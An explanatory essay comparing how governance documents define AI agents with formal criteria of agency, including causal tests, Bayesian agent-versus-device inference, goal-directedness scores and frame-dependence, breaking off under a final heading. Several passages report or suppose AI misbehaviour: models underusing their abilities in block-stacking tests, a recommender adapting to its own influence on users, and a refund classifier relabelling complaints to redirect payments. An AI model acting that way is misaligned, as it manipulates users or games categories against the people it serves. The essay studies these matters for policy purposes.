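# How governance documents define AI agents, compared with formal criteria of agency

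## What a definition of an AI agent has to do in a rule

The term "AI agent" is now commonly used, in a loose sense, for an AI system that pursues a goal by taking actions with little human supervision. Such a system edits files, books travel or sends emails, whereas an ordinary chatbot only writes replies. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, gives as examples Anthropic's programming agent Claude Code and OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent. Governments, standards bodies and AI companies have begun to write rules or guidance for agents, and anyone who writes such a rule has to specify which systems it covers.

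They have no agreed definition to borrow. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a compendium of tests and metrics, reports that the term still lacks one, and companies disagree even about simple cases. In CSIS's *Lost in Definition*, a brief from a Washington think tank, the writers compare the definitions that large firms publish. IBM and OpenAI exclude chatbots. The consultancy McKinsey suggests that anyone who has asked a model for a sonnet has already met a rudimentary agent. (In the law of agency the word means something else: a person who has authority to act for another.)

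### Tools and agents

In 2012, Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, drew an early, clear contrast between tools and agents. Both kinds of program first calculate, from the available data, which action would score highest on some measure. A tool then displays the result, perhaps with the likely consequences and the runners-up, and leaves the decision to the user, while an agent carries out the action. Google Maps, Karnofsky's example of a tool, scores several routes and shows the best one, which the driver is free to ignore. On this account, the same planning software can be a tool or an agent, depending on what its programmers have it do with the result.

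The contrast is clearest when a system finishes calculating before it acts. Critics objected that a program may have to collect data before it can score its options, and that collecting data is already a kind of action. Karnofsky replied that a tool takes its data as fixed, or at most has a short, preset list of safe ways to fetch more. That answer fits a route planner well but a coding agent badly, because a coding agent finds out what is wrong with a program largely by running it, so it alternates between calculating and acting from the start.

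### How a language model comes to act

A language model only produces text, so other software, which developers call the scaffold, has to act on that text for it to have effects. *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface* (Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues, 2026) describes a cycle in which the scaffold sends the user's request to the model, receives the model's output, executes any actions the output calls for, and returns the results so that the model can continue. The actions available to the model are its tools. In one common arrangement, the scaffold sends a list of tools that gives each one's name, what it does and which parameters it takes, and the model picks a tool and fills in the parameters. In another, the model writes commands, as a programmer would at a terminal.

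In their own experiment, for example, they gave agents six operations to perform on a private online code repository: find a particular open issue, create a branch, apply a supplied patch to a file, commit the change, open a request to merge it, and count the files in a directory. Afterwards they inspected the repository instead of relying on the agents' summaries, since an agent that failed can write the same summary as one that succeeded. The branch and the patched file are examples of external state, meaning anything outside the AI system that its actions can lastingly change, as are accounts and payments.

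Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems*, a study for the Australian government, reduce the cycle to three repeating steps: plan, act, observe. In their view, this loop makes a system an agent, and a system without it is not one. (They use "harness" for the software that runs the loop and "scaffold" for the added tools and memory, though "scaffold" more commonly covers both.) They acknowledge that self-driving cars, chess engines and rule-based automation have similar loops, but they think language-model agents differ in the generality of the tasks they can take on. A definition based on the loop alone would therefore cover many systems besides those that prompted the current rules.

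The model alone doesn't determine whether a system is an agent, either. Alier Forment and colleagues ran one fairly small model under different scaffolds, and although it completed the task under all of them, the cost varied by a factor of 139. *Mind the Gap* (Osmond and Jego, 2026) criticizes regulators who single out the most advanced models. It argues that a state-of-the-art model that only generates text has no agency, while an older and smaller one is highly agentic once someone puts it in a loop and lets it write to a database. This makes a rule harder to draft, because it has to define a combination of model, scaffold and permissions, and the company that assembles the combination is often not the one that trained the model.

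A fixed workflow also combines a model with tools, but programmers write its steps in advance and call the model only at set points. Anthropic's *Building effective agents* distinguishes workflows from agents on this basis, since the model in an agent directs the process and decides which tools to use.

### Coverage, duties and evidence

In a rule, a definition decides who has to comply. Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, splits a regulation's scope into what it regulates, whom, where and from when. A definition of "AI agent" would normally answer only the "what", and the other parts can exclude a system that fits the definition. For example, a clause in the European Commission's 2021 draft of the AI Act, which Schuett quotes, covered providers who placed AI systems on the market or put them into service. A provider who did neither had no duties under that clause,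 whatever the system was like.

A definition also determines which products a rule's duties apply to. New York City's Local Law 144, in effect since 2023, covers "automated employment decision tools", the software that employers use to screen applicants. According to *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), an employer may not use such a tool unless it has undergone a bias audit within the past year, information about the audit is public, and candidates or employees have received certain notices.

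A definition in a rule also has to make clear what evidence would settle a dispute. An operational definition does this by naming observable features that a person applying the rule can check. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) needed such a definition to decide which commercial products to catalogue, so it turned abstract properties into features an annotator could look for. "Goal complexity" became the ability to make at least three tool calls autonomously and reliably from a high-level instruction. "Environmental interaction" became write access to a computer together with the ability to choose tools. Someone with the documentation and a user account can check most of these features, but the threshold for tool calls is somewhat arbitrary, since nothing about complex goals makes three the right number.

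A formal criterion is a mathematical condition or measure that separates agents from other systems or gives the degree to which a system is an agent. Researchers have proposed several to capture the underlying trait, whereas an operational definition relies on signs of it. But an inspector may not be able to apply them. Schuett says a legal definition should be practicable, meaning that the people who apply it can decide a case with little effort from information they typically have. The Turing test fails this standard as a definition of AI because no court could run it in every case. A formal criterion that required new experiments on every product would face the same objection.

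### Thresholds and scales

Courts ultimately have to decide whether or not something meets a definition, as Schuett notes, so most legal definitions work as thresholds. Researchers tend to prefer scales. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025), grade agents on several dimensions, including goal complexity and generality. A scale can still serve a yes-or-no rule if it has a cut-off. Staufer and colleagues used a five-level scale of autonomy, from the user as operator at the lowest level to the user as observer at the highest, and included products from the second level up.

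Osmond and Jego warn that a regulator who reserves "agentic AI" for levels four and five creates a safe harbour for level-three systems, which already use tools and carry out multi-step plans. They would rather drop the scale altogether, because they think talk of "levels of autonomy" hides a structural change from a single pass through a model to a repeated loop.

*Inside the Scaffold* (Rombaut, 2026) examines the source code of 13 open-source coding agents and finds a continuum. At one end is Agentless, which runs a fixed pipeline with no feedback loop. Its developers reported that it could match or beat looping agents on a standard set of real software faults. At the other end is a system that searches through a branching tree of possible fixes. Seven of the 13 mainly run a simple loop. One, Aider, gives the model no tools to call and leaves the user to navigate the code. Osmond and Jego's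 test would probably sort most of these systems easily, but it would not measure how much the model decides inside the loop, which varies by degrees.

### Binding law and voluntary guidance

A definition needs to be more exact in binding law than in voluntary guidance. Binding law imposes duties on its addressees whether or not they agree, so higher law limits how vague it can be. Schuett cites the principle of legal certainty in the European Union and, in the United States, a 1926 Supreme Court decision that a statute violates due process if people of common intelligence must guess at its meaning. Voluntary guidance does not have to meet this standard, so it can use phrases like "limited supervision" and rely on willing readers to understand them.

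Loose definitions cause problems there too. CSIS warns that when a government asks for "agentic capabilities" without specifying them, vendors can nominally meet the request with very different systems, and the government may end up with a glorified chatbot or a system more autonomous than anyone realised. AI risk management is still largely voluntary, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, though a small number of jurisdictions are starting to turn parts of it into law. Osmond and Jego surveyed the field in March 2026 and found no widely adopted binding definition of agentic AI in major treaties, statutes or regulations.

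### Over-inclusion, under-inclusion and enforcement gaps

A definition is over-inclusive if it covers systems that lack the trait the rule targets, and under-inclusive if it misses systems that have it. Schauer (1991), in *Rules and the Rule of Law*, shows that one rule can easily be both. A minimum driving age of sixteen keeps some responsible fifteen-year-olds off the road and lets some reckless adults onto it.

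A definition of AI can cover too much or too little. *An Assessment of the AI Regulation Proposed by the European Commission* (2021), a critique from the Deggendorf Institute of Technology, argues that the draft AI Act's definition would class almost all software as AI. *Can we create a clear understanding of what agentic AI is*, an article on the OECD's AI policy site, notes that "agentic AI" generally refers to several coordinated agents. This is harmless as a description of usage, but a statute that adopted the wording would miss an agent working alone, however much damage it could do.

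Schauer argues that officials cannot simply correct such errors as they go, because a rule only works as a rule if they follow it even where it gives the wrong result. A police officer who enforces a 55-mile-an-hour limit has no power to decide which speeds are dangerous, whereas an officer told to "ensure safe driving" has a great deal. The two kinds of error also differ in how easily an official can correct them. Letting a guide dog into a restaurant with a "No dogs allowed" sign looks like a modest exception, while applying the sign to bears and pigs looks more like making a new rule. Schauer adds that this impression depends on which official mistakes one fears more. Still, it suggests that a regulator will find it easier to overlook a harmless system inside the definition than to pursue a dangerous one outside it.

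Many disputes will concern systems that a definition neither clearly covers nor clearly excludes. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart used an imaginary ban on vehicles in a park to argue that a rule has a core of clear applications and a penumbra of uncertain ones. *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park* (Schauer, 2008) recounts Lon Fuller's reply that the words alone could never settle any case. Even on Hart's view that some cases are clear, "agent" has a wide penumbra.

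An enforcement gap exists when a rule is meant to cover a harm or risk but its wording gives no authority the power to act on it. Local Law 144 probably has such a gap. According to *How Supply Chain Dependencies Complicate Bias Measurement and Accountability Attribution* (2026), the law leaves unclear whether an audit must cover the whole hiring system or can assess its components separately, so employers can define the audit narrowly. An employer might then comply fully without detecting bias that arises only when the components work together.

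Poor enforcement of a sound rule is a different problem, and redrafting the definition would not fix it. The New York State Comptroller audited the city's enforcement of the same law in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", citing mishandled complaints and inaccurate compliance reviews, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

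### Six test systems

Definitions that look alike on paper often come apart over particular cases, and the following six are useful for comparing them.

- A thermostat reads the temperature of a room and switches the heating on below a set point and off above it. It contains no language model and learns nothing.
- A chat assistant without tools takes a typed question and returns text from a language model. It cannot search the web, run code or open a file, so its answers change things elsewhere only if a person acts on them.
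- A recommender trained by reinforcement learning chooses which video or article each user of a platform sees next. Reinforcement learning improves a model by rewarding some outputs and penalising others, and in this case the reward depends on what users do afterwards, such as watching to the end.
- A refund workflow handles customer complaints in a sequence of steps that programmers fixed in code. A language model reads each complaint and sorts it into a category, and the code then pays the refund, refuses it or passes the case to a member of staff.
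- A coding agent with write access to live systems gets a task, such as repairing a fault in a shop's payment software, and its model chooses which files to read, which commands to run and when to stop. Its changes take effect in the software that customers are using.
- The same coding agent, used only in its developer's own tests, has the same model, scaffold and kinds of tools. The developer sets it practice tasks inside the company and has not released it to anyone else.

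## How researchers define agency formally

Most formal criteria of agency go back to an idea of the philosopher Daniel Dennett. People can often predict what a thing will do by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires and acted rationally on them. Dennett called this the intentional stance. It works well for animals and badly for falling stones, and on Dennett's view a system has goals to the extent that predicting it this way is useful. Several groups of researchers have put the idea into mathematics, and their versions disagree about systems as simple as a thermostat. (Other proposals exist too: *Active Inference* (2026) suggests intentionality, rationality and explainability as criteria for AI agency.)

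### A causal definition

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent, roughly, as a system that would switch to another policy if its actions came to have different consequences. A policy is the rule by which a system picks an action, given what it observes, and switching policy in this way is called counterfactual adaptation. One of the paper's examples is a firm that sets its price to maximise profit. If customers became more sensitive to price, and the firm knew this, it would probably change its price. A rock that happens to be the perfect size to block a pipe is not an agent under this definition, because a wider pipe would not make the rock any bigger.

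To turn this into a test, they use causal graphs, which are diagrams with a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly affects another. In their smallest example, a mouse stands in the middle of three squares and chooses to go left or right (D). The floor is icy, so its final position (X) is the chosen square with probability 0.75 and the opposite square otherwise. The cheese is in the right-hand square with probability 0.9 and in the left-hand one otherwise, so the mouse's position affects whether it gets the cheese (U). The graph is D → X → U.

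The graph so far doesn't show that the mouse has a goal, because a toy that always rolled to the right would produce the same three nodes and two arrows. Kenton and colleagues therefore pair each variable with a mechanism variable, which describes how it depends on the variables before it. The mechanism of X is the chance of slipping, the mechanism of U is where the cheese tends to be, and the mechanism of D is the mouse's policy.

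Mechanisms can affect one another too. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left, and the mouse can learn this over repeated trials, the mouse begins to go left. There is therefore an arrow from the cheese's mechanism to the mouse's policy, running from an outcome back to the choice that leads to it. Ordinary physical processes usually lack such arrows. For example, air temperature depends on altitude in the same way in a mountainous country as in a flat one.

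The ice helps to separate goals from means. If the floor were so slippery that the mouse usually slid the wrong way, its best plan would be to aim left to end up on the right, so its policy depends on the slipping as well as on the cheese. But if its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, the mouse would stop adjusting to the ice. Kenton and colleagues use this difference to label the cheese as the goal and the position as a means, so an experimenter doesn't have to know the goal in advance.

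For one decision and one outcome, the test comes down to four steps:

1. Name the decision and the outcome.
2. Change how the decision leads to the outcome, in a way the system can find out about.
3. Let the system respond, and compare its policy before and after.
4. As a control, cut the link so that the decision has no effect on the outcome, and vary the outcome by other means. The policy should now stay put. If it still moves, something other than the consequences of the choice is moving it.

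Kenton and colleagues prove that their full procedure recovers the correct graph under strong assumptions, including that agents respond optimally to every change and that the experimenter can make all the changes the procedure needs. Under weaker assumptions, the procedure still finds the decisions but may also label other things as decisions.

### The test on a refund workflow and a coding agent

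The same steps apply to commercial software. The coding agent with access to a shop's live systems might have two commands for finishing a job. "Release" publishes its changes to the live payment software, and "preview" sends them to a practice copy. The decision is which command the agent runs, and the outcome is whether the live software works.

A tester now swaps what the two commands do and updates the documentation that the agent reads at the start of each job. If the agent then mostly runs "preview", its policy has changed along with the consequences of the commands. As a control, the tester disconnects both commands from the live software and lets a separate team's repairs determine whether the software works. The agent's choice of command should not vary with the outcome of those repairs.

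A capable coding agent would very likely pass, since it chooses commands largely by reading documentation and looking at results. It could fail if the tester left the old documentation in place and the commands returned no output, because the agent would then have no way to learn of the swap. That failure would not be evidence about agency, since the definition concerns systems that have had a chance to learn of the swap.

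In the refund workflow, the decision is whether to pay, refuse or pass the case to staff, and the outcome is whether customers with good claims get their money. The tester alters the payment system so that an instruction to pay cancels the claim and an instruction to refuse sends the money. Many customers complain, but the program still sends the same instruction for every claim in the "faulty goods" category, because a programmer wrote that step in advance. The policy doesn't change, so the workflow is not an agent by this test.

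The language model inside the workflow might pass the test, even though the workflow is fixed. Suppose the decision is now the category that the model assigns to a complaint, and the tester adds a line to the model's instructions saying that complaints marked "faulty goods" no longer lead to refunds but complaints marked "late delivery" do. If the model then starts to mark broken kettles as late deliveries, it has adapted to the change in who gets paid, and it passes. It fails if it goes on sorting accurately. The flow chart would look the same either way, so someone would have to run the experiment to find out.

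### Frozen policies and the choice of variables

Kenton and colleagues do not count a thermostat wired to a heater as an agent, because it would behave the same way if someone changed the heater to cool the room. They do count the thermostat together with the process that created it, because designers who had known about the change would have built a different thermostat.

Kenton and colleagues treat reinforcement learning the same way. Once training ends, the learned policy is frozen and generally will not adapt if its actions start to have different effects. The training process is an agent because it would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy generally is not. Kenton and colleagues concede that having to consider a system's creation may seem inconvenient, but they regard it as an insight because simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness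 from the process that made them.

This is a serious problem for regulators, because companies commonly sell AI products whose model stays fixed between updates, and on a strict reading none of these would be agents, including the coding agent. That reading seems too strict for language models. The model's weights stay the same, but what the agent does on a job depends on the documentation, error messages and notes it receives. The definition alone doesn't settle whether this counts as a change in policy. It doesn't if "policy" means the complete mapping from every possible text to a next action, but it does if "policy" means how the agent does its job in a given setting. Kenton and colleagues observe that it is easy to tell a human in words that an action now has different consequences. The same is true of a language model, which favours the looser reading.

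In 2021 Tom Everitt and others proposed training recommenders to maximise the clicks predicted by a model of the user, instead of actual clicks. They hoped this would remove any incentive to change users' opinions. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers commonly fit such a user model to past data. In that case, a change in how people react to recommended content changes the predicted clicks, and therefore the recommender's policy. The recommender would then be adapting to its own influence on people, although the proposal's ordinary causal graph did not show this.

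Judgements about agency also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Kenton and colleagues illustrate this with three variables: the blueprint for a thermometer, the finished thermometer, and whether its readings are correct. With all three in the graph, the blueprint is a decision and correct readings are the goal. Leaving out only the blueprint makes the thermometer the decision, and leaving out only the readings makes it the goal. All three descriptions are reasonable, because someone did design the thermometer for a purpose, but they place the decision and the goal in different parts of the system.

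The procedure can also misplace the boundary between agents. When a human and a robot share exactly the same goal, it treats all their decisions as belonging to one agent. Kenton and colleagues consider this an error and hope to correct it. Until someone does, the procedure is unreliable for deciding whether a programmer and their coding agent are one agent or two.

### Agents and devices

An earlier criterion requires no experiments on the system at all. In 2018, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, imagined an observer who sees a system's inputs and outputs and has two ways to explain them. A device explanation says directly which output follows which input. An agent explanation supplies a goal and supposes that the system usually takes the best action for reaching it, with some errors. The observer starts with even odds and applies Bayes' rule:

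$$P(\text{agent}\mid\text{behaviour})=\frac{M_g}{M_g+M_d}$$

Here M_g is the probability of the behaviour under the agent explanations, before the observer saw it, and M_d is the same for the device explanations. Each is a weighted average over many explanations. In the ideal version for devices, each extra bit needed to write an explanation down halves its weight, so an explanation that is a long list of special rules gets little weight.

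"Agents and Devices: A Relative Definition of Agency" tests whether a system's behaviour is better explained as a device reacting to its inputs or as an agent pursuing a goal. The test was tried on a triangle moving around a small grid with four coloured balloons. The device explanation assumes that the triangle reacts only to the cell in front of it and its own last move, which still allows about 100 trillion different sets of rules. The agent explanation assumes that it is heading for one of the balloons. A triangle that ran in circles for 25 steps was classified as a device with near certainty, while one that went straight to the magenta balloon was classified as an agent at odds of more than 900 to 1. Even a triangle that took 66 steps to reach a balloon 36 steps away was classified as an agent, because simple reactions would rarely have got it there.

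A triangle that turned whenever it met a wall was classified as a device. A one-line rule explains its movement, though an onlooker might say that it wanted to avoid walls. The result depended partly on the list of goals, because all four agent explanations were about balloons and none was about avoiding walls.

Orseau and colleagues treat the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. They find a much clearer case for the intentional stance in the policy network of AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, which can play at a high level without searching ahead. A mechanical description of the network would consist mostly of an enormous list of weights, whereas "it wants to win at Go" takes six words. Under the causal test, however, the same network is generally not an agent once training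 has ended, because it would not change how it plays if someone changed what counts as winning.

Kenton and colleagues raise two objections to this approach. First, a system that makes a single yes-or-no choice already has a very short description, so a goal can't shorten it. Second, the approach considers only what the system actually does, so it may mistake an accidentally perfect system, like the rock in the pipe, for an agent. The refund workflow illustrates the second objection better than the rock does, because the rock's device explanation, "it stays where it is", is already about as simple as an explanation can be. The workflow's code may run to thousands of lines, while "it pays customers who have good claims" is short. An observer could well prefer the agent explanation, even though the code would stay the same if the consequences of the workflow's actions were swapped.

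The result also depends on the observer. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the result a subjective probability that reflects what the observer already knows and can compute. A customer who sees only the workflow's decisions and an engineer who has read its source code could both apply the formula correctly and get different results. That is tolerable in a theory of explanation, but in a legal test, a product's status would depend on who examined it.

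### A score for goal-directedness

MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, replace the choice between agent and device with a number, maximum entropy goal-directedness or MEG. They ask how much a supposed goal helps an observer to predict what the system does. The goal takes the form of a utility function U, which assigns a value to each outcome. For every level of success that a system could have at U, they construct the prediction that assumes that level of success and otherwise leaves the behaviour as random as possible. They then take whichever of these predictions fits the behaviour best, and measure how far it beats blind guessing:

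$$\mathrm{MEG}_U(\pi)=\max_{\pi^{*}}\;\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_{D}\left(\log \pi^{*}(D\mid \mathrm{Pa}_D)-\log\frac{1}{|\mathrm{dom}(D)|}\right)\right]$$

In the formula, π is the system's actual policy and π* ranges over the predictions. The sum covers each decision D. Pa_D is what the system can observe when it makes that decision, and |dom(D)| is the number of options it has. E is an average over what the system actually does.

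A single choice between two options makes this concrete. Suppose the system takes the option that serves the goal with probability p, where p is at least 0.5. A prediction gives that option some probability q. The average of the logarithm is highest when q equals p, and blind guessing gives each option one half, so with logarithms to base 2 the score is

$$1+p\log_2 p+(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

which is 1 minus the binary entropy of p, in bits. Entropy measures how unpredictable the choice is.

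| Probability of the goal-serving option | Score in bits |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 |
| 0.6 | 0.03 |
| 0.8 | 0.28 |
| 0.9 | 0.53 |
| 1 | 1 |

MacDermott and colleagues calculate a score of 0.19, out of a maximum of 0.69, for a mouse that goes towards the cheese with probability 0.8. They use natural logarithms, so dividing by 0.69 converts the score to bits and gives 0.28 out of 1, as in the table. Scores rise very unevenly with accuracy. A system that picks the right option six times in ten scores almost nothing, and one that picks it nine times in ten scores only about half the maximum.

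Three properties of the score matter for anyone writing it into a rule. First, a mouse that avoids the cheese nine times in ten also scores 0.53, because the cheese's location predicts its behaviour just as well. MacDermott and colleagues note that giving worse-than-random results a negative score would fix this. Second, the score adds up over decisions, so ten separate choices, each with a 90% chance of success, give 5.3 bits. A fixed threshold in bits would therefore cover systems that do long tasks more readily than systems that do short ones. Third, the score is always zero for a goal that the system cannot affect.

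Easy goals produce low scores because more policies do well at them by chance. In an experiment on a small grid with a cliff, MacDermott and colleagues measured policies that were optimal for goal areas of different sizes. The score was 37.8 (in natural logarithms, over many steps) for a goal area of one square and 18.9 for four squares. Another version of the measure, for unknown goals, searches a whole class of utility functions for the one that predicts best. It would suit someone who suspects a recommender of steering its users but can't say in which direction. In the same experiment, this version gave scores between 32 and 36 for every size of goal area.

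This criterion and the causal test give very different results for simple machines. A thermostat that always switches correctly scores the full one bit per decision, as long as only one setting is correct each time. A refund workflow that can only pay or refuse, and does what its goal requires in 95 per cent of cases, scores about 0.7 bits. Both fail the causal test, because neither would change its behaviour if its actions had different effects. MacDermott and colleagues acknowledge that MEG describes a system only under the conditions in which it was measured, and suggest that measuring it again after interventions might fix this.

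However, their method gives a degree instead of the causal test's yes or no, and they have run it, though only on toy problems. They also object that Kenton and colleagues never define what makes a variable a mechanism. A diagram of the mouse's situation can include mechanism variables or leave them out, and the causal test finds an agent only when they are included.

MEG scores also depend on which variables the assessor chooses. If the class of possible goals is rich enough, any system that always gives the same output for the same input is maximally goal-directed towards its own outputs. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a language model on the text it writes would not be very informative. A chat assistant without tools could get the maximum score for its own text and zero for the contents of a file it cannot open. If an assessor doesn't think to measure the outcome a system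 is pursuing, the score will be misleadingly low. Computing MEG also requires running different policies in the system's environment, which a regulator could rarely do for live payment software.

### Measurements on language models

A weak system can try hard and fail, and a measure based on success will tend to underrate it. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, therefore measure how much of its own ability a model uses:

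$$\mathrm{GD}=\frac{\text{actual result}-\text{result of random actions}}{\text{result at full use of the model's ability}-\text{result of random actions}}$$

All three results are averages. Suppose random stacking gives towers 15 cm high, a model's skills would allow 17 cm, and its towers come to 16.5 cm. Its score is its actual gain over random stacking, 1.5 cm, divided by the possible gain, 2 cm, which gives 0.75. A model with poor stacking skills still scores 1 if it uses them fully.

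The hard part is finding out what a model could do. Everitt and colleagues used tasks that split into smaller ones, all involving simulated blocks. In one, the model had to build the tallest possible tower from two blocks. It could measure each block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error with a standard deviation of 10 per cent of the block's height. In a separate test, the model only had to estimate the height of one block. They used its errors in that test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured equally well while building. Other tasks were to divide blocks into two towers of nearly equal height, to build those towers while a fifth of the actions went wrong at random, and to do everything together.

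Researchers tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025. Most fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and continued without taking them. GPT-4o was nearly perfect at building a given arrangement when that was the whole task, but it did no better than the other models on the larger task, and this gap lowered its goal-directedness score.

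Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its results, and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse. Even with encouragement, it performed well below what its measured abilities would allow. The models ranked in roughly the same order across the tasks, which is some evidence that the score reflects a stable trait.

The experiment was limited to one simulated environment and models without elaborate scaffolds. Everitt and colleagues left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies. They also measured only the goal stated in the prompt, so a model that stopped early because its training had rewarded brevity would look unmotivated. The eight models tested are long out of date, so the method now matters more than the ranking. A high score wouldn't show that a system is dangerous, since a weak model can get a perfect score.

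In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a model's internal representations as well as its behaviour. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, find its way to a goal square on 300 grids that varied in size and number of walls. It made more mistakes on larger grids and on grids with more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task and not to quirks of the layout.

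One result suggests that the model was also responding to something other than its goal. When the grid contained a key but no door to open, the model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and 75 per cent of its wrong moves were towards the key. Arghal and colleagues conjecture that the model had learned to associate keys with progress in games.

They then trained small classifiers, known as probes, to read the model's internal activity and reconstruct the map it was working from. The best general-purpose probe identified about 70 per cent of cells correctly. It placed the model and the goal roughly where they were but recorded the walls poorly. On average, about 58 per cent of the model's mistaken moves would have been right on the reconstructed map. Many of the model's mistakes therefore look like sensible moves based on a bad map, and a purely behavioural test would have counted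 them as a lack of goal-directedness.

The evidence that these internal maps drive the behaviour is weaker. Altering the model's internal activity changed its moves only when the researchers altered every layer at once, and they leave the causal link open. Still, they give good reason to doubt that behaviour alone can show whether a system pursues a goal. An inspector using their method would need access to the model's internals, which outsiders don't have for most commercial models.

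### Agency relative to a frame

For each of these criteria, someone must choose details such as the variables, the observer's prior beliefs or the candidate goals before the calculation can begin. Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that such choices are unavoidable. They start from a common account in which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its actions to pursue that goal. They argue that each condition holds or fails only relative to a prior commitment, and they call the set of these commitments a reference frame.

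The boundary between an agent and its surroundings is the clearest example. In an illustration from the physicist Niels Bohr, a person holds a stick, which can count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on the activity. For a learning algorithm that uses a neural network, one could draw the boundary around the whole network or only its last few layers, and that choice can even change which policy is best. The argument about the source of action relies on Kenton and colleagues, who say that finding an agent is relative to the choice of variables.

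Even trivial systems can be described as having goals. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees perfectly fits the description "its goal is 20 degrees", and a rock can be said to have the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. Dismissing such goals as meaningless requires a principle, such as Dennett's requirement that the description be useful, and that principle is part of the frame. Adaptation raises the problem already seen with the coding agent. A fixed policy responds differently to different inputs, so it adapts if any change of output counts, but not if only a change in the rule itself counts.

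Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical and leave a formal proof to later work. They call the choice of frame arbitrary, but their examples show only that someone has to choose. Some choices may still be better than others for a given purpose. They leave open how to choose well, though they mention predictive or explanatory power as a possible standard. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) finds conceptual and technical problems in the definition by MacDermott and colleagues, and goes further than Abel and colleagues by concluding that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively.

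Both arguments are compatible with a single official decision on whether a product is an agent, if a rule fixes the frame of reference. Speed is also relative to a frame, and speed limits work because everyone measures speed against the road. A rule on agents could similarly define the system as the model together with its scaffold and permissions, and the relevant outcomes as changes to files, accounts and payments. The decision would hold only within that frame.

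Unlike with speed, a company can gain from disputing the frame of reference used to judge agency. If it wants to stay outside a rule on agents, it could draw the boundary around the model alone, which only produces text, or point out that the model's weights are frozen. Both arguments are available if the rule doesn't address these points.

### Four questions for a definition

These criteria suggest four questions to ask of any governance definition of an AI agent.

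- **Does it test adaptation to changed consequences?** A definition can list tools and permissions without doing so, and would then treat a refund workflow and a coding agent alike if both can make payments. Short of a full causal experiment, a definition could ask for simpler evidence, such as whether the system changes its approach when an action stops working.
- **Does it name a goal?** MacDermott and colleagues can score a system only against a particular goal or a class of possible goals, and Everitt and colleagues measure only the goal in the prompt. A definition that mentions "pursuing goals" leaves open whether it means the user's instruction, the developer's training objective, or whatever best predicts the behaviour.
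- **Does it give a degree?** The causal test gives a yes or no, while the other criteria give a probability or a score. If the score adds up over decisions, any cut-off has to allow for the length of the task.
- **Does it fix the system's boundary?** The thermostat is an agent with its designers and not without them. For a commercial product, the boundary could enclose the model alone, the model with its scaffold, or both of these together with the company that keeps retraining the model, and the answer affects which company has to comply.

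## OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions

OpenAI and Anthropic have each published several definitions of an AI agent since 2023, written for different readers, including policymakers, programmers and managers. Even an ordinary system such as a refund workflow is an agent under some of these definitions but not others.

### Agenticness

OpenAI's most detailed definition is a scale. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, a white paper that OpenAI published in December 2023, see no clear line between agents and systems like GPT-4, OpenAI's main model at the time. They define "agenticness" instead, which is how far a system is able to "adaptably achieve complex goals in complex environments with limited direct supervision". It has four components:

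- Goal complexity is how hard the system's goals would be for a person to achieve, and how wide a range of goals it can achieve. A system that correctly answers questions about programming and law has more of it than one that only sorts the questions into "programming" and "law".
- Environmental complexity is how complicated the settings are in which the system succeeds. Several fields of work, many interested parties, long time spans and outside tools all add to it. A program that plays every board game expertly has more of it than one that plays only chess.
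- Adaptability is how well the system copes with new or unexpected circumstances. Human customer-service staff have more of it than a rule-based system, because they can deal with a request that nobody has made before.
- Independent execution is how far the system can reliably achieve its goals with little human intervention or supervision. A car that can drive itself in certain circumstances has more of it than a car that always needs a driver.

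The components give a clear answer when two systems differ mainly in one respect, as in each of these examples. Most real comparisons are harder because the systems differ in several. A chess program pursues a goal that very few people could achieve, but in a tiny environment and with no supervision. A travel assistant pursues an easy goal in a complicated environment, and checks with the user before it pays for anything. Which is more agentic depends on how much each component counts, and Shavit and colleagues' definition includes no weights, units or score above which a system is an agent.

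These omissions seem deliberate. "Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems" describes agenticness as a property, not a category, and suggests that many or all of its recommended practices would apply under other definitions too. That is reasonable for a list of good practices, since a company can add safeguards as its systems become more agentic without deciding when they became agents. A legislature that borrowed the definition would have to add a cut-off.

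It would also have to sort out an overlap between agenticness and capability. Shavit and colleagues call agenticness conceptually distinct from how well a system performs and how general its abilities are, but they include the range of goals a system can achieve in goal complexity, and reliability in independent execution. Switching to a better model would therefore usually make a company's product more agentic, even if the product's tools and permissions stayed the same.

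### One coding agent under two kinds of supervision

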